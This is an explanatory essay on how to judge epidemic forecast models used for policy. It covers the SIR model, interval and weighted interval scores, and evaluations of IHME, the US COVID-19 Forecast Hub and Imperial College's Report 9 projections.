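# Forecast models as policy inputs: judging a projection with large error and contested assumptions

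## Forecasts, projections, scenarios and counterfactuals

A forecast model is a set of equations, or a computer program, that turns assumptions about the present into numbers about the future. Central banks run such models before setting interest rates, and water authorities do so before building flood defences. In an epidemic, health ministries use them to decide how many hospital beds to prepare and whether to close schools. Epidemic models became publicly controversial in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, because governments restricted ordinary life partly on the basis of model results, and some projected death tolls were far from the actual ones.

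The UK government decided how to respond to Covid-19 before it had reliable data. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023), who led the Imperial College group that supplied much of the UK's modelling, told the country's pandemic inquiry that uncertainty is greatest early in an epidemic of a new virus, when there is no previous outbreak to learn from. By 13 March 2020, it had become clear that true cases in the UK were several times higher than earlier estimates, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. Infections can grow quickly while ministers wait for better figures. If they double every five days, a fortnight's delay multiplies them by about seven. A minister may therefore have to act on a number that could be wrong by a factor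 of two or five. How much weight that number deserves depends first on whether it is a forecast, a projection, a scenario or a counterfactual.

### One number under four labels

In an invented example, a new virus reaches a country of ten million people, and in March a modelling group gives the government a figure of 88,000 deaths. The government closes schools and offices in April. By the end of the epidemic, 31,000 people have died. Whether the group was wrong depends on what it was claiming.

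Suppose the group offered the figure as a forecast, a statement of what will happen. A forecast has to account for everything that might affect the outcome, including the government's response and the public's fear, so the group cannot excuse an error by pointing out that the schools closed. The actual toll of 31,000 deaths counts against the forecast. How much depends on the prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. A 95% interval of 70,000 to 110,000 deaths would have been far too high. An interval of 25,000 to 200,000 would have contained the outcome but told the minister little.

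A projection describes what would happen if stated conditions held. Here the conditions might be that the government imposes no restrictions and nobody changes their habits. Those conditions lapsed in April, so the final toll neither confirms nor refutes the projection. Other evidence can still confirm or refute it. For example, blood surveys might show that the virus kills far fewer of the people it infects than the group supposed, or a similar country that did nothing might have few deaths. Ferguson describes the difference between forecasts and projections as one between "what will" and "what if" questions, and adds that actual policies rarely if ever match the modelled ones.

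A scenario is the set of conditions on which a projection rests, such as a policy, a level of compliance or a virus variant. Strictly, the projected death toll is not part of the scenario, though newspapers might write of "the 88,000-death scenario". A scenario can be criticised as implausible or irrelevant, for example by citing phone data showing that people had already begun to stay at home in March. A reasonable worst case, which planners use to size hospitals and mortuaries, is a scenario chosen to be severe but plausible, and it is not a prediction.

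A year later, ministers use the same 88,000 as a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened under conditions that did not occur. They subtract the actual death toll of 31,000 and announce that their restrictions saved 57,000 lives. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the schools had stayed open, so the claim depends on indirect evidence: whether the model reproduces the 31,000 when the modellers enter the actual restrictions, and how far people had cut their contacts before the government ordered them to.

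Real counterfactuals can mislead when the number is clear but the condition is not. The UK inquiry's executive summary stated that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have cut first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the wording "modelling has established" overstated the certainty. It had also checked with Ferguson, whose evidence supplied the 48%, and learned that the modelled alternative moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive. He conceded less about the condition, replying that the academic paper behind the figure had not made it clear. The regulator seems to be right, because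 anyone who reads the 23,000 as the effect of moving the lockdown order alone is also crediting the order with the effect of an extra week of voluntary measures.

Usage in the field is looser than these four definitions. Marc Baguelin, a member of the UK's committee of pandemic modellers, SPI-M-O, uses "projection" for an extrapolation that holds present conditions constant and "scenario" for one in which they change. The workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness* records his complaint that people call all of these forecasts. *Chapter 5* of the UK's official technical report on the pandemic likewise describes SPI-M-O's projections of a few weeks as assuming no change in policy or behaviour. In autumn 2020 these projections showed that, without such a change, daily hospital admissions in England could match or surpass those of the spring. Yet Ferguson cites the committee's medium-term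 projections as an example of formal forecasting. If a new lockdown had then kept admissions low, the output would have failed as a forecast, but as a projection it would have been untested, because policy had changed.

A set of projections can also be deliberately turned into a forecast. Forecasts rest on assumptions too, as Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, but a forecaster includes the uncertainty about those assumptions in the stated range. They argue that a set of projections becomes a proper forecast if the scenarios span the important uncertainties and each one has a probability. In the invented country, suppose the group gave a 10% chance to unchanged behaviour, with 88,000 deaths, and a 90% chance to a halving of contacts, with 31,000. The average is about 37,000, which matches neither scenario, and the forecast still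 includes a 10% chance of 88,000 deaths. That 10% would be hard to justify.

### The basic epidemic model

The figure of 88,000 comes from the simplest model in the field, which descends from work by Kermack and McKendrick in the 1920s. It sorts the population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered, hence its name, the SIR model. Write s, i and r for the three shares. Anyone who has stopped being infectious counts as recovered, including, a little grimly, the dead. The shares change over time as follows:

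ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

New infections arise at the rate βsi, because each one requires an infected person to meet a susceptible one. The rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. The rate γ is how quickly people stop being infectious, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Multiplying β by this duration gives the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, which is the average number of people one case infects before there is any immunity or change in behaviour. The reproduction number, R, is the same average later, after immunity and caution have lowered it. Infections grow while R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. To stop growth from the start, a government must block a share 1 − 1/R0 of transmission, which is half if R0 is 2 and three quarters if it is 4.

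R0 depends on people's behaviour and surroundings as well as on the virus, as Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) stress in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, so the same virus can have different values in a crowded city and a scattered village. Modellers cannot measure R0 directly. Early in an epidemic, they infer it from how fast cases grow and from the generation time, which is the interval between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. In the SIR model the average generation time is 1/γ, and *Stochastic epidemics in a heterogeneous community* (2020) gives the link as R0 = 1 + α/γ, where α is the early growth rate. If cases double every five days, α is about 0.14 per day. The same case counts then imply an R0 of 2.4 if the generation time is ten days, but 1.7 if it is five.

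The equations also fix how many people the virus infects before it runs out of hosts. Dividing the first by the third gives ds/dr = −R0s, so the susceptible share falls as s = exp(−R0r), if nearly everyone starts out susceptible. At the end nobody is infected. Call the share who ever caught the virus z; then r = z and s = 1 − z, and

z = 1 − exp(−R0z).

*Bounds on R0 and final epidemic size* (2026) notes that when R0 is above 1, this equation has exactly one positive solution, the size of a major outbreak. There is no simple formula for the solution, but it can be found by repeatedly substituting each result back into the right-hand side. With R0 = 2.4, a starting guess of 0.5 gives 0.70, then 0.81, and the values settle at 0.879. About 88% of the population catches the virus, and the other 12% escape infection by chance.

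That share is well above the 58% at which new infections stop outpacing recoveries, because many people are still infected at that point and go on infecting others while the epidemic declines. Generation time is important for estimating R0, but *Modeling complex systems* (2021) shows that, for a given R0, the final size does not depend on how generation intervals are distributed. A slower virus with the same R0 therefore infects as many people but takes longer.

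Getting from infections to deaths takes one more number, the infection fatality ratio or IFR, the share of infected people who die. It is lower than the death rate among confirmed cases, because many infections never reach a test. In February 2020 modellers estimated it partly from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship with an outbreak on board. If the IFR of the invented virus is 1%, the toll is

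10,000,000 × 0.879 × 0.01 ≈ 88,000 deaths.

If people halve their contacts for as long as the virus circulates, the reproduction number falls from 2.4 to 1.2 and 31% of the population is eventually infected. About 31,000 people die, nearly two thirds fewer than if contacts had not changed.

All this assumes uniform mixing, in which everyone is equally likely to meet and infect everyone else. Real people differ, and the differences usually make an epidemic smaller. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, the epidemic is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. If half of the ten million are three times as easy to infect as the other half, with the average unchanged, R0 is still 2.4, but the final size drops from 88% to 77%, and the toll from 88,000 to 77,000, because the most susceptible people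 tend to be infected early. According to the paper, the result depends on which average is held equal. If the two populations instead have the same average exposure a person can withstand, the uniform one may have a much smaller epidemic.

### Kinds of model

The SIR model is mechanistic, meaning that its equations describe how infection passes from person to person. A modeller can therefore change transmission, for instance by halving β, and see what follows. Mechanistic models that track only the number of people in each group are called compartmental. They run fast and need few inputs, but they represent nearly every policy as a cut in contacts, so closing schools and isolating the sick differ in the equations only in the size of the cut.

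Curve-fitting finds a mathematical curve that closely follows recorded cases or deaths and extends it, without modelling how the disease spreads. This can predict well for a week or two. Ferguson considers such statistical models poorly suited to longer horizons or to predicting the effects of interventions, because the curve does not represent contact between people. Memon and colleagues note that a model can make accurate short-term predictions even if its structure is wrong.

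Individual-based simulations also model how infection spreads, but in more detail. The program holds a record for every person in an artificial population, places each one in a household and perhaps a school or workplace, and uses random draws to determine who infects whom. Because the results vary from run to run, modellers run it many times. It can represent policies such as keeping the families of sick people at home, which a compartmental model can hardly represent. CovidSim, the program behind Imperial College's much-disputed report of March 2020, is an individual-based simulation. The added detail requires data, though, and Ferguson himself advises that a simpler model is often better when the data cannot support a complicated one.

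An ensemble is a single forecast made by combining several models; SPI-M-O typically combined eight to twelve. A baseline is a deliberately simple rule used for comparison, such as assuming that cases stay at their present level.

### Three sources of error

*The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) represents a model's output as q(ξ, M, S), where ξ is the set of input values (940 in CovidSim), M is the model's structure and S is the scenario. Any of the three can be wrong while the other two are right.

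In the invented epidemic, each of them could account for the gap between 88,000 and 31,000. An input value might have been wrong. If the IFR was 0.35% and not 1%, the virus could have infected as many people as projected and killed about a third as many. Or restrictions might have halved contacts while everything else in the model was correct, in which case the scenario did not occur and the model was not at fault. Structural error is harder to identify because it depends on which conditions the group stated. Suppose the only stated condition was that the government would impose no restrictions, and it imposed none, but frightened people stayed at home anyway. The model would then be at fault for omitting the effect of fear on behaviour. If the group had also stated that nobody would change their habits, the same behaviour would have counted as a departure from the scenario. Modellers settle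 this distinction when they write down their conditions, and if they write them vaguely, critics and defenders can each classify the error afterwards to suit themselves.

Some of the numbers fit more than one category. Edeling and colleagues treat R0 as part of the scenario, following the layout of results in the Imperial report. It could just as well be an input value, since modellers estimate it from data and may estimate it badly.

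We cannot distinguish these explanations from the death toll alone, but we could with an antibody survey. It would find antibodies in about 88% of people if the assumed IFR was too high, and in about 31% if contacts had halved. Howerton and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction for real projections in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. They assess how close each scenario came to events before judging the models that used it.

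Published ranges seldom cover all three sources of uncertainty: the inputs, the model's structure and the scenario. Edeling and colleagues ran CovidSim thousands of times with different input values to produce their range, and they point out that the results hold only for the given structure and scenario. A 95% interval made this way can correctly reflect uncertainty in the inputs and still miss the outcome by a wide margin if, for example, the scenario assumes people will go to work and they stay home.

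## Calibration and skill against later data

A forecast is easier to test than a projection or a counterfactual, because testing it only requires waiting for the outcome. Suppose the modelling group in the invented country forecasts each coming week's deaths. One week it gives a 95% prediction interval of 100 to 200, and 260 people die. One miss proves little, since a sound 95% interval should miss about one week in twenty. After a year of forecasts, a minister can check whether about 95% of the intervals contained the actual number of deaths, and whether the forecasts were more accurate than a guess made without a model.

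### How to score a forecast

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies later observed. The usual check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated prediction intervals. Suppose a group forecasts 52 outcomes in a year and gives a 95% interval for each. If 49 outcomes fall inside their intervals, coverage is 94%, close to the stated 95%. If only 30 do, coverage is 58% and the group was badly overconfident.

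Coverage is easy to fake. A forecaster could give an interval of zero to ten million deaths for nineteen weeks and an absurd one for the twentieth. That would earn exactly 95% coverage and tell the minister nothing. Forecasts therefore also need sharpness, which means narrow intervals. The interval score combines the two in one number:

(u − l) + (2/a)(l − y)₊ + (2/a)(y − u)₊

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval, y is the outcome, and a is the probability left outside the interval, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The small plus signs mean that a negative bracket counts as zero, so the penalty applies only when the outcome falls outside the interval. Lower scores are better. The group's interval was 100 wide and the outcome was 60 above it. Since 2/0.05 is 40, the score is 100 + 40 × 60 = 2,500. A rival who had said 50 to 300 would have scored 250, the width of that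 interval. If 150 people had died, the group would have scored 100 and the rival 250.

The factor 2/a makes honest reporting the best strategy. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the upper end of a 95% interval by one death. The extra width always worsens the score by 1, but the penalty for a miss falls by 40 if the outcome is higher still. Raising the end therefore improves the expected score as long as the forecaster believes the chance of a higher outcome exceeds one in forty, or 2.5%. The same reasoning at the lower end leaves 2.5% below, so the best interval to report is the 95% interval the forecaster actually believes. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper, meaning that nobody can expect a better score by reporting probabilities they do not hold.

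Most forecasters now publish several intervals around a median, and the weighted interval score, or WIS, combines them:

WIS = [w₀|y − m| + w₁IS₁ + … + w_K IS_K] / (K + ½)

In this formula, m is the median, K is the number of intervals and each IS is an interval score. The usual weights are ½ for the median and a/2 for each interval. The interval weights cancel the factor 2/a, so each death by which the outcome misses an interval adds the same amount to the score, whichever interval it is. The WIS is in the units of the forecast, here deaths. If a forecaster gives only a single number, the WIS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

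Suppose the group and its rival both gave a median of 150, and the group added a 50% interval of 130 to 175 while the rival added one of 110 to 200. With 260 deaths, the WIS is 85.5 for the group and 57.5 for the rival. With 160 deaths, it is 7.5 for the group and 13.5 for the rival. The more confident forecaster scores slightly better in ordinary weeks and much worse in a bad one, so the ranking depends on how many bad weeks the test includes.

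The WIS also tends to grow with the epidemic, because errors are larger when more people are dying. A score of 50 might be excellent in January and poor in June. Relative WIS, the usual measure of skill, adjusts for this by dividing a model's score by a baseline's score on the same forecasts. A value of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline, and a value above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline. Teams sometimes skip weeks or places, possibly the difficult ones, so evaluators first compare each pair of models on the forecasts both made, then scale the results so that the baseline equals 1.

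### The IHME model in spring 2020

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, produced the best-known American forecasts of the first wave. It published its first national estimates in late March 2020, and within days Deborah Birx, the White House's coronavirus coordinator, cited them at a press briefing.

The original model was an exercise in curve-fitting. It assumed that total deaths per head in each place follow an S-shaped curve,

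D(t) = (P/2)[1 + erf(k(t − t₀))],

where P is the final level, t₀ is the day on which deaths peak, and k determines how steep the curve is. The error function, erf, is the running total of a bell curve, so daily deaths rise and fall in a symmetrical bell. The team fitted the three numbers to recorded deaths and adjusted them for how quickly each place had imposed social distancing. Wuhan, where the epidemic had nearly run its course, served as the main guide to what distancing would achieve. Where an American state had not yet imposed all the measures, the model assumed that it would do so within a week.

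This method needs no estimate of R0 or of the IFR, and death counts were more reliable than case counts when few people could get a test. Its weakness is that it assumes the shape of the curve in advance, so projected deaths must fall as fast as they rose and the model cannot produce a second wave. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, objected in mid-April that the model had "no epidemiologic basis" and that few places had yet completed a curve that could show its shape. They doubted that American measures would work as well as China's, which were stricter and began after only 17 deaths. Theo Vos of IHME told KQED that the team was becoming more confident that it could use data from places abroad to help estimate the curve's shape.

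Jewell and colleagues also complained that the model's estimates were volatile. On 27 March the model put New York's eventual deaths at 10,243, with a range of 5,167 to 26,444. Three days later the figure was 15,546, with a range of 8,016 to 22,255. The central estimate had risen by half, but it was still well inside the first range, and a range that wide should lead a reader to expect revisions of that size. A more serious complaint was that the ranges, though broad, did not account for errors in the death counts or uncertainty about the curve itself.

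*A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared daily deaths in New York State from 25 March to 5 June with daily prediction intervals from four models. The models came from IHME, the independent forecaster Youyang Gu, the University of Texas at Austin and Los Alamos National Laboratory. For forecasts up to fourteen days ahead, 45.7% of outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals of IHME's first version, when only 5% should have. In early April IHME revised the model and widened the intervals to between about 300 and 2,000 deaths a day, but 26% of outcomes still fell outside them. A further revision on 4 May narrowed the intervals again, and 47.4% of outcomes fell outside.

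The other models had different faults. Gu's intervals missed 31.1% of outcomes overall, though they improved after the beginning of May. The Texas intervals missed 14.6% of outcomes one day ahead and 67.5% fourteen days ahead. The Los Alamos intervals did better further ahead, missing 40% at one day and 9.1% at fourteen. Chin and colleagues judged them the closest to their stated 95% coverage, but the Los Alamos forecasts began only on 16 April, too late for New York's main decisions.

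Problems with the data caused part of this failure. The four teams trained their models on three different records of New York's deaths, and one record showed a negative number of deaths on 19 April because of a correction. A model of the underlying trend cannot predict when a county will report a backlog. That may be why some versions of IHME's intervals did worse one day ahead than seven days ahead. If the epidemic itself were the main source of error, one would expect the intervals to do worse at seven days.

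The same problem weakens the study's most striking result, that only 10.2% of all predictions came within 10% of the recorded count. When the expected number of deaths is 100, the daily count differs from it by more than 10% on about three days in ten by chance alone, so even a forecaster who knew the true average would miss that often. Irregular reporting adds to the error. Chin and colleagues also did not compare the models with a baseline, so their test shows poor calibration but not whether the models had skill. The coverage figures are stronger evidence, because a 95% interval for a recorded count should allow for how deaths are recorded.

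IHME's forecasts for intensive care beds were worse. Those made from 25 to 31 March for bed use on 1 April had intervals roughly 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, but none contained the actual number because the model greatly overestimated how many patients would arrive. From the third week of April it underestimated bed use. Late that month it projected that New York would need no intensive care beds for COVID-19 by mid-May, because its symmetrical curve ended the epidemic while hospitals still had patients.

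Chin and colleagues link New York's decision to discharge more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients into nursing homes to inflated expectations of bed demand. They may be right about the expectations, but the directive dates from 25 March, the same day as the first IHME forecast in their test, so other projections are more likely to have prompted it.

People disagree about whether the IHME model should be scored as a forecast. In early April it estimated that about 60,000 Americans would die in the first wave, but 107,000 had died by the end of May. Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, argues that the 60,000 was a projection. IHME stated in a heading on its website that it assumed "full social distancing through May 2020", which much of the country never had. But IHME's director, Christopher Murray, defended the work by saying, "We were willing to make a forecast." Schroeder's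 reading seems fair for the national total but is much less convincing for the New York results. New York had closed its schools and non-essential businesses by late March, so the condition largely held there. Also, most people who will die within the next two weeks have already caught the virus, so a change in distancing comes too late to affect them.

On 29 April the IHME model projected 72,433 US deaths by 4 August. The Jakarta Post's *Virus model sees near doubling of US deaths* (2020) reported that the country had already recorded about 68,000 by 4 May, the day IHME raised its projection to 134,475. The old projection had allowed for only about 4,400 more deaths in three months. IHME (2020) attributed the increase to rising mobility and to the easing of restrictions that it expected in 31 states by 11 May. WNC Times' *The latest projection from the University of Washington's Institute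 for Health Modeling* (2020) reprinted release text that also cites changes to the death model and gives a range of 95,092 to 242,890. IHME had combined its curve for deaths with a model of transmission, and it said the hybrid could predict a resurgence if states relaxed their mandates. The US count had passed 150,000 by 4 August, which was above the new central projection but within its range.

The headline number changed through April and May for at least three reasons: new data, new assumptions about what states would do, and a new model. Only the first is ordinary updating. The changes of model also make the record hard to use, because the March version's errors are weak evidence of how reliable the May version was. Chin and colleagues concluded that modellers should specify performance tests in advance, as doctors do for clinical trials, and that models should pass them in real time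 before officials rely on the results.

### Death forecasts at the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub came close to providing such a test. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set it up in April 2020 with the Reich Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Teams submitted forecasts every week in a common format, so nobody could adjust a forecast after seeing the outcome. The Hub asked for forecasts rather than projections, but most teams made assumptions about policy and behaviour, and only seven of the 28 models in the main evaluation explicitly allowed behaviour to change during the forecast period.

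That evaluation, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer and colleagues, 2022), covers weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. To qualify, a model had to supply complete forecasts for one to four weeks ahead in at least 47 of those weeks. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, which give a median and eleven intervals. The baseline used the latest week's deaths as its median for every future week and set its intervals from the size of past weekly changes. Scoring weekly totals removed much of the daily noise that had affected the New York test.

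Eighteen of the 28 models had less error than the baseline, three of them by 2% or less. The best was the Hub's own ensemble, which combined all eligible submissions, at first by averaging them and later by taking the median. Its relative WIS was 0.61, meaning 39% less error than the baseline. It was rarely the best forecast for a given state and week, but it was the only model to rank in the top half more than three quarters of the time. Officials have good reason to want that consistency, because they must choose a source before knowing which model will be right that week.

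Coverage was mostly below the stated level. Only the ensemble and UMass-MechBayes, a model from the University of Massachusetts, came within five percentage points of 95%, and three models were below 50%. A few of the results show that calibration and skill did not always go together.

| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
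| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| IHME-SEIR | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| Hub baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 3.17 |

IHME's later model, IHME-SEIR, represented transmission. It had 21% less error than the baseline, but two in five outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals. A hospital manager could therefore have used its central estimate but should have ignored its upper bound. The baseline had much better coverage. The model in the last row had nearly the same coverage as the baseline but three times the error, probably because a few forecasts missed by enormous margins. It is also an ensemble, so combining models does not guarantee a good forecast.

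Errors grew with the horizon, the length of time between a forecast and the outcome. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. However, 19 models had a lower average WIS than the baseline four weeks ahead, compared with 11 one week ahead. Models can become less accurate but more skilful relative to the baseline as the horizon lengthens, because the baseline assumes that the future will resemble the current week, which is less reasonable for next month than for next week.

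Few teams forecast further ahead. Cramer and colleagues say in their summary that error at twenty weeks was three to five times the error at one week, but their detailed results show 2.9 to 4 times, based on the only two teams that forecast all fifty states that far ahead. Most of the increase came from forecasts that were too low, because the models underweighted the possibility of another wave.

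The averages also don't show when the errors occurred. Models tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During the waves in North Dakota in late 2020 and Florida in 2021, when hospitals most needed good forecasts, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Cramer and colleagues warn against relying on scores from such weeks alone, because a model that predicted a surge every week would score well on them.

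### Case forecasts and turning points

Forecasts of reported cases did worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between July 2020 and December 2021. The total overstates the amount of independent evidence, because 97% of the forecasts were for individual counties, and forecasts for counties in the same wave tend to have the same error. The method was similar to that for deaths, with a median and three intervals for each forecast up to four weeks ahead.

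According to the paper's summary, most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but only 7 of 22 teams beat it for states and 11 for the country as a whole. Coverage of the 95% intervals was as low as 23% for some teams, and only one team reached 90% at every geographic scale. Forecasts were generally less skilful for small counties than for states, although officials might most want forecasts at the county level.

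Forecasts failed mostly when the trend turned or steepened. Lopez and colleagues used estimates of R to divide each state's epidemic into periods of growth, peak, decline and trough. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50%. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week forecasts for states and territories had coverage below 50%. Confident forecasts of an increase were most common at the peak, just before cases fell. The models often predicted that cases would rise but underestimated how fast. Even the baseline, which always predicts a flat line, beat most teams in these growth periods because its intervals were wide enough to reflect its uncertainty.

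The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. The last set, published as Omicron spread, had the worst weighted interval score (WIS) of the whole period, and cases in most places fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they come later. Someone forecasting deaths three weeks ahead can use the infections already reported, and nearly all the death models used case counts as an input. Routine health data contain no similar early sign of cases. The death forecasts have a good record, but they come too late to help a government prevent a wave, because the infections have already happened by the time a rise in deaths is predictable. They can still help a hospital find staff.

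### Machine learning and newer methods

Some of the Hub's competitors relied on machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data without a modeller specifying how infection spreads. The best case forecaster in the study by Lopez and colleagues, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models, using weights its makers chose by hand each week. It was also the only team whose coverage reached 90% at every scale. But it submitted forecasts for only about two thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, so it made no forecasts during the Delta or Omicron waves. Lopez and colleagues could not determine whether its success came from the learning methods, the data or the weekly human judgement. Among the death forecasts, GT-DeepCOVID, a neural network from Georgia Tech, had a good relative WIS of 0.75, but UMass-MechBayes, a compartmental model, did better with 0.63.

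More recent work tries to improve forecasts near the peak. Purely statistical methods often extend a rising trend indefinitely because they don't account for the virus running out of people to infect. In *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025) add this mechanism with a single number, θ. They multiply each forecast by exp(−θ × the sum of the forecast values), which lowers a forecast more when it implies more infections. They choose the θ that would have made past forecasts most accurate.

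In tests on three standard statistical methods using US hospital admissions, the correction reduced the average error of the central COVID-19 forecast by 8.2% to 12.5% from October 2020 to September 2023, and by about 21% on average during the first Omicron wave. For influenza, it reduced the error by 17.6% to 23.2% from January 2022 to May 2023. Applied to the Hub's ensemble, it improved the WIS by 5.2% overall and by 10% before and during peaks. These gains come from retrospective tests on past epidemics, which are easier than forecasting a live one. The correction can only lower a forecast, so it reduces overshoot at the top of a wave but doesn't help when a forecast fails to anticipate the wave, which was the more serious error in the Hub's record.

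The way modellers fit a model can also change its score, even if the equations stay the same. *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (Karami, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of fitting compartmental models to simulated epidemics and to real data from the 1918 influenza pandemic, the Bombay plague of 1896–97 and COVID-19. Least squares chooses the parameter values that best match the data, while Bayesian estimation starts with a range of plausible values and updates it as data arrive. The Bayesian fits tended to predict better before the peak, and their intervals were generally more reliable. Least squares did better after the peak in the real outbreaks and often had the lower (better) weighted interval score (WIS). A ranking from the decline of one epidemic may therefore not hold for the start of the next.

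### From four weeks to six months

A minister deciding whether to close schools for a term needs to look much further ahead than four weeks, and a good four-week record is weak evidence of a model's accuracy at six months. Small errors in the assumed growth rate compound over time. If cases grow by 10% a week and a model assumes 5%, its forecast is about 17% too low after four weeks, which an ordinary prediction interval might well cover. After 26 weeks, the true figure is more than three times the forecast. People also change their behaviour over six months, governments change policy and new variants may appear. A four-week death forecast largely avoids these problems because many of the infections that will lead to those deaths have already occurred.

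There are also far fewer chances to check a six-month forecast than a four-week one. The 79 weeks of the death evaluation contain 19 separate four-week periods but only three six-month periods, and three outcomes are too few to show whether a 95% interval contains the outcome 95% of the time. Using fifty states adds less evidence than it seems to, because a new variant reaches them all within weeks of one another. The Hub accepted forecasts for up to twenty weeks ahead, so it never tested a six-month forecast. The separate US Scenario Modeling Hub did cover six months, but it published projections rather than forecasts.

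## Judging a projection whose conditions were not met

The conditions that a six-month projection assumes rarely hold. The best-known example is the figure of 510,000 deaths in Great Britain from *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which Imperial College published on 16 March 2020, a week before the UK's first lockdown. That figure assumed conditions that never held, though critics often compare it with the much lower number of recorded deaths. *Report 9* also included dozens of projections for conditions closer to the actual ones, and those projections were too low.

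### Report 9's inputs and projections

The Imperial team adapted an individual-based simulation originally built for influenza. They took R0 to be 2.4, based on how fast cases had grown in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They used an IFR of 0.9% (95% range 0.4% to 1.4%), estimated from Chinese cases and adjusted to the ages of the British population. It rose with age, from 0.002% in children under ten to 9.3% in people aged 80 and over. They assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment and that 30% of those would need critical care. They chose the starting size of the simulated epidemic to match the number of deaths recorded by 14 March.

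In the simulation with no control measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour, 81% of the population caught the virus. About 510,000 people died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. A simple calculation gives a similar figure for Great Britain. If 81% of about 65 million people are infected and 0.9% of those infected die, there are roughly 474,000 deaths. The 81% is itself close to the 88% that the simple SIR formula gives for the same R0. The detail in the simulation mattered mainly for comparing policies.

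In Report 9, Ferguson and colleagues projected 510,000 deaths if the government did nothing and nobody changed their habits, a scenario they called unlikely. Public debate usually dropped the second condition. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour without any orders. A minister weighing a lockdown would have wanted to know how many people would die if the government issued no orders and a frightened public took its own precautions. Report 9 has no projection for that, which seems a more serious fault than the difference between 510,000 and the final toll.

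The report then considers mitigation, which slows the epidemic without stopping its growth. The best three-month package isolated people with symptoms, quarantined their households and kept people over 70 away from others. It halved the deaths, to about 250,000, and cut peak demand for critical care by two thirds. Demand was still eight times the available capacity, so Ferguson and colleagues recommended suppression, which aims to push R below 1.

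The suppression simulations covered two years without a vaccine. Each used one of five thresholds, ranging from 60 to 400 new COVID-19 patients in intensive care a week. Distancing, along with school and university closures in the packages that included them, began when the weekly number passed the threshold and stopped when it fell to a quarter of that threshold. The ranges below cover all five thresholds.

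| R0 | No controls | Isolation, household quarantine and general distancing | Isolation, general distancing and closures | All four measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 44,000–47,000 | 6,400–30,000 | 5,600–26,000 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 61,000–68,000 | 9,700–39,000 | 6,900–31,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000–98,000 | 12,000–53,000 | 8,700–39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000–120,000 | 20,000–71,000 | 12,000–48,000 |

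### Comparison with recorded deaths

The UK adopted all four measures in March 2020, so the last column is the closest to its policy that spring. The match is not exact because the lockdown of 23 March also kept many people away from their workplaces, a step that Ferguson and colleagues mentioned but did not simulate.

The UK's official count of people who died within 28 days of a positive test was about 41,000 in mid-August 2020 and 73,500 at the end of that year, and had passed 160,000 by March 2022. (The count includes Northern Ireland, which the Imperial figures leave out, but that adds only about 2%.) Every suppression figure in the table is below the two-year count. The highest figure for all four measures with an R0 of 2.4 is less than a quarter of that count.

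This replaces an apparent overestimate with a probable underestimate, so it does not vindicate the model. It is also hard to say how much of the two-year gap came from errors in the model, because the scenarios left out so much of what happened. More transmissible variants raised the number of deaths, while vaccines lowered it from December 2020. Ministers also eased and reimposed restrictions on their own timetable instead of following a fixed threshold for intensive care.

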